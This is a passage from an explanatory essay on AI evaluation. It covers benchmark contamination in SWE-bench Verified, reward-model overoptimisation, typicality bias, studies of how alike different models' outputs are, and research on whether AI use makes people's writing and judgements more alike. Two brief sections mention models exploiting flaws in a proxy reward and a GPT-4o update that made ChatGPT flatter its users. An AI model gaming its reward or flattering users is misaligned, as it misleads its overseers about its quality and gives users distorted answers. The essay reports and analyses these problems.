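These results refute the idea that the largest models can only reproduce what they learned. They provide less evidence about how often the models are wrong. In mathematics, a system can try thousands of arguments and keep the one that passes a check. Someone who asks for advice about a business plan or a divorce has no such check, and a model that has learned prejudices from its training text can pass them on undetected. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge also describes guiding Claude's approach until near the end.

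### Overfitting to public tests

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with agreed scoring. If the problems or their answers get into the training data, which is called contamination, a model can score well by remembering them. Scores can also mislead without contamination, because developers keep whichever methods score best. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model on 500 problems, and every version has a true success rate of 70%. Chance alone moves each score by about two percentage points, and if the versions err independently, the best will score about 75%. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that an entire field can overfit a popular benchmark in this way, even if every developer acts in good faith.

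SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI could do software engineering on its own. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

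The first is that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, not far above the record at the time.

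The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 turns for each problem. All three recalled details of some problems or their official solutions word for word. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

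The two faults make each other worse, because when a test rejects correct solutions, a model that has memorised the official one has an advantage over a model that works out its own. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

Three rival companies had the same problem because the benchmark came from public code that many developers use for training. A small developer using that code would have the same problem, and could also inherit it from someone else's model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested open base models, which other developers adapt for their own purposes, on 20 benchmarks. Some could reproduce whole questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some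 models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

Model size seems to affect how much a leaked test inflates scores. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a finding that contamination inflates scores about 2.5 times as much in models with 8 billion parameters as in models with 1 billion. But *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that further training on fresh data weakens the effect, though its largest model had only 344 million parameters. A large developer can also better afford OpenAI's preferred solution, private tests written by experts, but outsiders can't easily check scores on tests they can't see.

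### Old questions and new ones

If high scores came mainly from memory, models should do much worse on questions written after their training data ends. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests this with 40 tasks in which AI agents try to rediscover published scientific findings. The scores below are for an agent using GPT-5, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the original findings.

| Difficulty | Findings published before the cutoff | Findings published after it |
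|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 18.2 | 22.5 |

An agent using the older o4-mini scored 64.6 on old easy tasks and 42.1 on new ones, but at medium and high difficulty it did worse on old tasks than on new ones. These differences are very uncertain because each group has so few tasks, but they do rule out a collapse on new work.

*InteractBench* (2026) reports a similar result for programming contests. As it restricted its test set to increasingly recent problems, the scores of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, changed gradually, with no sudden drop. Gradual change is harder to interpret, because contests may get harder over time and old problems may leak into training data little by little.

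*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates these by using control models whose training data extends past every problem in the set. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of the problems from before its cutoff and 45% of those from after it, while the control models succeed on 70% of the earlier problems and 60% of the later ones. The later problems are evidently harder, which accounts for 10 points of the model's 15-point drop. The other 5 points are its estimated gain from leaked problems.

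Memorisation still contributes to the scores of recent models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hide one answer option from a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the missing option substantially less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

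### Pursuing a stand-in for what people want

Siddarth and colleagues' complaint was about targets. In preference tuning, the target is a high score from a reward model, which is trained to imitate human raters. Goodhart's law applies to that score as it does to any other proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with those of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

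They tried two methods. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself towards answers that the proxy scores highly. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold score $R$ followed these curves:

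$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The value of $\alpha$ sets how fast real quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for illustration, choosing the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 when $n$ is about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 by $n=60{,}000$, even though the proxy's scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

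Larger proxies with more training data did better, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. These models are small by current standards, but the result counts against the idea that a larger model must exploit its rater more.

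Sohl-Dickstein argues more broadly in his 2022 essay *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* that if people pursue a proxy efficiently enough, the goal it stands for eventually ends up worse than if they had done nothing. Focusing on test scores can improve schools at first, for example, until teachers spend so much time on exam technique that pupils learn less. He regards overfitting as the same phenomenon and suggests borrowing its remedies, such as stopping early or adding randomness to decisions.

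This does not happen with every proxy. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution, and the noise varies as much as the quality. Choosing an answer that scores two points higher then gains one point of quality on average, however high the score. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error cannot explain why their gold scores fell. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy differs very widely from the goal. If such large differences are common enough, the highest scores may go mostly to answers that exploit a flaw in the proxy, and pursuing higher scores can do harm.

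Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that quality under this method still rises and then falls, in a similar pattern to training with a reward model. Smaller models also relied more on crude features such as answer length.

### Whether a larger developer has a worse proxy

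A large developer can pay for more human judgements, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much that helps. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer with $M$ comparisons that lets its model move a divergence of at most $K$ from the original can improve average quality by no more than

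$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt in question. The reason for the second limit is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the developer has no information about the quality of any others. The best of a large number of random draws from a normal distribution improves only very slowly as the number grows.

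If $pM$ is 1,000, the data can support a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$. Making ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only 14%, to $4.5\sigma$. Optimising harder than the data supports can make the answers worse, so Aouad and colleagues advise increasing $K$ only in proportion to $\log(pM)$.

They tested the predicted dependence on data using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, even when noise changed a third of the preferences. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fitted about as well. With either curve, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns.

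A small developer would therefore have much the same problem as a large one, probably slightly worse. Centralised deployment passes a rater's error to everyone at once, as when an update to GPT-4o in 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, but it does not make the error larger. More developers would help only if their raters had different weaknesses.

Training a model towards a single target can make errors larger when users want different things. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, a developer that trains for the majority will disappoint the rest, however accurately it measures the average preference. Siddarth and colleagues' argument about local knowledge is strongest in cases like this. Different developers could serve the two groups, but a single developer could also serve both by letting users choose how detailed the answers are.

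## How similar the outputs of different models are

When a developer tunes a model towards the average preference, its answers usually become less varied. Asked fifty times for a metaphor for time, most current models will repeatedly compare it to a river, though a model could in principle give fifty different metaphors. If other companies' models do the same, people gain little variety by switching between them.

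### Why a model repeats itself

Before any tuning, a language model continues text roughly as people would, so common answers come up often and unusual ones now and then. Preference tuning changes those odds, partly because raters like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that raters tended to judge the more predictable answer more helpful. In their model, an answer's reward depends on its real quality $q$ and on how predictable it is:

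$$\text{reward}=q+\alpha\log p_0+\text{noise}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that an untuned model gives the answer, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, with zero meaning no bias. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one untuned model and 0.65 using another.

Preference tuning maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the untuned model. Among answers that are equally good, each one's probability after tuning, $p_1$, satisfies

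$$p_1\propto p_0^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Tuning raises each probability to a power greater than one, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. For example, if $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, the power is 4.

| Time is a ... | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| river | 40% | 72.3% |
| thief | 30% | 22.9% |
| weaver | 20% | 4.5% |
| candle | 10% | 0.3% |

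Two answers from this model would match 30% of the time before tuning and 58% afterwards, although all four metaphors are equally good. A perfect reward model would not prevent this increase, because it would reproduce the raters' bias. The measured $\alpha$ shows that the bias exists, but not how much it sharpens a real model's answers, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues averaged the log-probability over the tokens in each answer, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

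Sharpening makes a model repeat itself, but it makes two models alike only if they already favoured the same answers. Suppose a second untuned model is the same except that it gives "thief" 40% and "river" 30%. The two models' answers would match 29% of the time before tuning and only 33% afterwards. Similarity between companies' models therefore depends heavily on what they learned before tuning. In Duke University's *AI vs human creativity*, the computer scientist Emily Wenger points out that commercial models all learned from the same internet and have the same goal.

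Variety also falls during supervised fine-tuning, the stage usually before preference tuning, in which developers train the model on example answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues followed one 70-billion-parameter model through its training and scored the diversity of its poems, with 100% meaning that the poems had nothing in common. The score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference tuning, so about 70% of the loss came before preference tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of another model. The version trained to reason at length lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, while the ordinary chat version lost most during preference tuning.

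Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, attribute part of the loss of variety to the fixed markers that chat systems place around each message. Tuning does not always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the texts they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

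### The *Artificial Hivemind* study

Most research on this subject measures similarity with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

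which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is $24/25=0.96$. The score reflects topic, format and wording as well as ideas, so two essays on the same question can score highly even if they disagree.

The best-known study of similarity between models, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), uses this measure. It tested more than 70 models on 100 queries, taken from a collection of 26,070 real chatbot queries that have many acceptable answers, and reports the results for 25 models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same query was above 0.8. Answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

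Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

In their most widely cited example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. The answers formed two main groups, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

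They also had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and compared the ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. The automatic scores matched the average human rating less well when people thought the answers were about equally good, or disagreed about them. This could also reduce variety, because if a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher, preference tuning will favour that answer.

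### A stricter comparison

As with shared errors on multiple-choice tests, the result depends on how much similarity to expect anyway. A description of phone cases and a metaphor about time have almost nothing in common, so nearly any two sensible answers to the same question will look similar by comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

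They identified different ideas both by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer's main idea from the text alone. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and 32% and 20% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8, roughly two to three times the share. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but this doesn't explain all of it. The averages of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models also look less striking, since two answers with different ideas would score about 0.71.

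This comparison could also miss some real similarity. All the answers came from models, and any style the models share would make even answers with different ideas more similar. Human answers to the same questions would help, but when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers, they suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones rather than two clusters. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, the sculptor in 18.4% and the weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. In the original data, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The two-dimensional chart was misleading because it captures only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the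 embedding model.

This finding corrects the description of the results more than it weakens the claim that the outputs are similar. If one metaphor appears in 80% or 90% of answers, the answers are arguably less varied than two clusters would suggest. Many of the rare metaphors appeared only in answers that listed several. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

But individual models' answers varied less for time than for any of the eleven other topics that Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen in advance, which included love, silence and food. People may also favour the river as a metaphor for time, a comparison that goes back to Heraclitus. If so, the models could be reproducing human habits fairly accurately.

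Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on a threshold. They picked out the 50 most similar answers to each question, which came from about eight different models on average. If each model's answers were alike and different from every other model's, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models remain partly distinguishable, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people.

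The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges some of these problems. It describes the comparison with answers to different questions as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline, and calls the two clusters visually prominent regions of the chart. But the basic measurement has held up. In the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so these models were no more varied on this measure than the older ones.

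### How models compare with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on three standard tests of creativity. In the first, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In the second, they start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett gave the tests to 102 people and 22 models, but used only seven models, each from a different developer, in the main comparison.

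The table gives the average originality of individual responses, and the variability between different respondents, measured as one minus the similarity of their answers.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variability: models | Variability: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

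Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but they resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Someone judging a single answer would not notice this similarity, nor would a rater who sees only a few answers at a time during preference tuning.

Part of the gap could come from format, because models tend to write longer answers in a similar style. When Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt to make the lengths closer, and then compared only one-word uses, the gap between people and models fell from 0.28 to 0.14. The game in which players named a city or a colour also suggests that models' answers are more alike than people's, and it does not rely on embeddings.

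Using models from several companies seemed to add little variety. On the test of unusual uses, five of Meta's Llama models had a variability of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for unrelated models, a difference that was not statistically significant. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reporting on the 2026 journal version, says that models from the same company were more alike. Even so, on these figures the difference between companies is tiny compared with the difference between models and people.

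Whether models are becoming more alike depends on what researchers measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models released since 2023 and finds that their answers to creative prompts, including the 100 from *Artificial Hivemind*, have become more similar over time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses 25 measures and finds that between 2024 and 2026, models became more repetitive but not more like one another overall. The embeddings of their outputs grew more similar, while their wording, finer details of content and ways of addressing the user grew further apart.

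Similarity between models' outputs matters more for some questions than others. Models should all give the same boiling point for water, for example. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, so people must first decide which differences matter to them.

Differences in values clearly matter. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, people chose among answers that were more secular or more traditional, and that stressed self-expression or economic and physical security. The scores based on these choices varied widely within each country and centred on the balanced answers. In English, all 21 models tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression.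 The range of values in the models' answers covered only 41% of people's scores.

Some of the variation between people is due to chance, because each person's score is based on at most about fourteen choices, but chance does not explain why all 21 models lean the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards tradition and security.

### Getting more varied answers

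Raising the temperature makes a model choose its words more randomly, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that it did not reliably bring a wider range of values into the answers. In the example of the four metaphors, a temperature of 4 would exactly reverse the sharpening if each metaphor were a single token. But temperature affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. If the right token has a probability of 99% and ten wrong ones have 0.1% each, a temperature of 2 lowers the right token's probability to 76%. The chance of getting 50 such tokens right in a row then falls from 61% to about one in a million.

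A method called min-p is meant to avoid this problem by excluding any token whose probability is below some fraction of the most likely token's, and choosing more randomly among the rest. Jiang and colleagues tested it at a temperature of 2, with a fraction of one tenth. It produced fewer near-identical answers, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% above 0.8. They originally concluded that solving the problem required changes in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, especially as the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected don't show that it increases diversity.

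A model gives more varied answers when asked for several at once. If it writes five jokes in one reply, it can avoid repeating the earlier ones, whereas five separate requests are likely to produce the same joke each time. Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, also asks the model to state a probability for each answer. In one of their examples, three separate requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced a woman named Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

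Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from separate requests. People also rated how similar pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well helped more with poems and stories, but it may not help with factual lists. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage when asked only for up to 100 answers to simple questions, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better when asked for probabilities.

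According to an AI judge, the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, though less for larger models. Versions that told the model to think first or spread the answers over several turns improved quality in larger models. Precision on questions with many correct answers stayed close to 100%. The extra variety can also make better training data. Small models trained on 1,000 maths problems written with the basic method averaged 36.1% on maths tests, compared with 32.8% without this training. Those trained on problems from separate requests averaged 30.6%.

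Telling a model to be creative has a less certain effect. Wenger and Kenett's boldest instruction, which included a promise of $200 for the best score, raised variability on the test of unusual uses from 0.459 to 0.576, compared with 0.738 for people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled from 20%, and the researchers did not test whether the writing was good.

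Developers can also use prompts to collect better data for preference tuning. If raters see four versions of the same secular reply to someone who is grieving, developers cannot learn from their choices that some of them would have preferred a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when they drew four answers separately from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed the values of economic and physical security 30% of the time. When they asked one model for four answers representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. If each separate answer had the same chance of expressing traditional values, it would take about 23 answers to have a 60% chance that at least one did.

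They then tested how well models could learn each set of values from the different kinds of data, using an AI judge to pick the preferred answers. Models fine-tuned on answers drawn separately expressed the chosen values better than the original model only about half the time, as expected by chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on varied answers from a single model did better about 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model can therefore be more useful for teaching a set of values than separately drawn answers from 21 models. These figures measure only how well an answer expresses the values, so they don't show whether its quality suffered.

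The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree as well as what they prefer on average.

Other methods change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that keeps rare, high-quality answers in the preference data and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *PRISM* (2026) reports that its method preserved variety while models learned to solve maths and coding problems. Variety is useful during this training because a model that keeps trying the same solution is unlikely to find a better one.

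Jiang and colleagues now see changes in training and changes in use as parts of one solution, but they worry that changes in use leave too much work to users. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can add the necessary instructions to every user's prompts.

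## Whether people who use AI write, judge and research more alike

However alike the models' answers are, they make people more alike only if people adopt them. In the game in which players named a city or a colour, two copies of one model gave the same answer 58% of the time, and two people did so 14% of the time. Suppose a share $a$ of a population copies the model's answer and everyone else thinks of their own. Suppose also that a copied answer matches someone's own answer no more often than two people's answers match. The chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer is then

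$$0.58a^2+0.14(1-a^2).$$

The chance is 16% if one person in five copies, which is hardly more than without AI, and 25% if half do. The effect grows with the square of $a$ because both people must have copied. If the copiers used many different models, whose answers matched 36% of the time, the 25% would fall to about 20%.

This sum leaves out the variety that AI can add by helping people produce work that would not otherwise exist, such as a story in English by someone who could not have written it without help, or a study that used to be too expensive. A population's work becomes less varied only if copying removes more variety than this new work adds.

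### Stories and metaphors

The experiment that started most of this research found that access to AI ideas made people's stories better but more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who had done badly on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

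The stories written with AI ideas were also more like one another. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are small on that scale but larger relative to the unaided writers' scores, which spanned only 8.1 points from lowest to highest. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while the collection becomes less varied.

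Some of the narrowing may come from giving every writer ideas from the same model with the same instructions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the experiment with 300 plots from ten different AI personas. Writers given these plots produced stories as varied as those of people working alone, with some evidence of greater variety when each writer saw just one plot. A single company could vary the personas in this way for all its users, so centralised deployment need not make their stories alike.

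The effect also depends on which part of the work people hand over. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, had 644 people write metaphors in English for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. About half were native speakers, and the rest had 34 other first languages between them. One group worked alone. A second group saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. The third group thought of their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain them. The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the centre of the others on the same subject, so lower figures mean more variety.

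| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors from AI made the collection less varied, while explanations from AI had no detectable effect on the metaphors. But when Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, both kinds of help made the texts more alike. People who come up with their own ideas but use AI to explain them may therefore still sound more alike.

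Non-native speakers who had help with explanations produced slightly more varied metaphors than native speakers working alone. If AI brings more non-native speakers into English-language writing, the total variety could grow. Dong and Yakura also suggest that AI metaphors remove this extra variety. Their evidence is weaker here, since the gap between the two groups did not shrink by a statistically significant amount.

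Dong and Yakura gave three AI models each participant's background and asked them to write as that person. Every simulated collection was less varied than every human one, including the one by people who had seen AI metaphors.

### Essays and conference papers

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) worry mainly that AI changes what people say. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, including 12 who refused to let it write anything. Their essays covered much the same range as those of the 45 people without a chatbot. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, and 68.9% more of them were neutral, a relative increase like going from, for example, 40% of essays to 68%. The heavy users said their essays were less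 creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied as everyone else.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a chatbot write for them, and would have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people with access to the 45 without would avoid this problem, but would show roughly half the effect if the light users were unaffected.

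In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues had three models use an expert's comments to revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The students' own revisions had been small and moved the essays in different directions. The models made larger changes, all in much the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar correction dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The students never saw these versions, so the test doesn't show how much of the models' revisions a writer would accept.

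Published writing better shows what people accept. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. It compared papers from 2021 to 2023 with those from 2024 to 2026, the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT. The typical paper's vocabulary became 18.9% more varied on a standard measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. The paper concludes that the prose did not homogenise.

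The vocabulary result only weakly supports that, because it measures variety within each paper. If every author adopted the same fifty new words, each paper's vocabulary would be richer, but the papers would be more alike. Shared phrasing is a more direct test. From 2009 to 2020, about 0.39% of the four-word sequences in a sample of 25 papers appeared in at least two of them. The share rose to 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three years too early for ChatGPT to have started it, and it ended when AI use was probably at its highest.

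CHI authors did change their style quickly, and in a common direction. A statistical model that used only function words, such as "of" and "into", correctly identified which of two papers came from the later period 86% of the time. When the researchers split the years around 2014 in the same way, the model was right only 58% of the time. But writers in a field can all change their style without becoming more alike, for example if everyone's sentences get denser by the same amount.

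### After people stop using the tool

Doshi and Hauser, Dong and Yakura, and Abdulhai and colleagues all studied single writing sessions and didn't have the same people write again later without AI, so their results can't show whether the similarity lasts. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that such research has covered only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and users.

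Other studies suggest that AI can influence people even after they stop using it. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others, who gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Kosch and colleagues also cite research by Yakura and others on podcasts, which found that academics began to use words typical of ChatGPT more often in unscripted speech after its release.

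These habits can also fade. In CHI papers, the word "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, and was back to 0.06 by 2026. Kosch and colleagues think this is most likely because newer models stopped producing it. If so, authors were leaving the model's wording in their papers without picking up the habit themselves, and one company's update can add a habit to a whole field's writing or remove it.

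### Reviews and forecasts

AI may also be making people's judgements more alike. A detection tool classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human and one fully AI-generated review. The AI reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, and focused less on clarity and relevance and more on reproducibility and whether a method would work at larger scale. Differences between papers cannot explain this, since each paper had both kinds of review, but reviewers who have AI write their reviews might have been more lenient anyway.

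In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for a similar influence on forecasters. Spiro gave three models 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, so Spiro described the models as "a single oracle with noise".

That figure is less striking than it looks because of how Spiro calculated it. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast on a question. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would both have an error of −0.5 whenever the answer was yes and +0.5 whenever it was no. Their errors would correlate perfectly, even though neither had made any judgement.

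Better forecasters have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose two forecasters are well calibrated apart from a constant lean towards yes or no, and that among questions with the same outcome, their forecasts are unrelated. If the errors of each have variance $v$, and a share $\pi$ of the questions resolve as yes, the errors will have a correlation of

$$r=\frac{v}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

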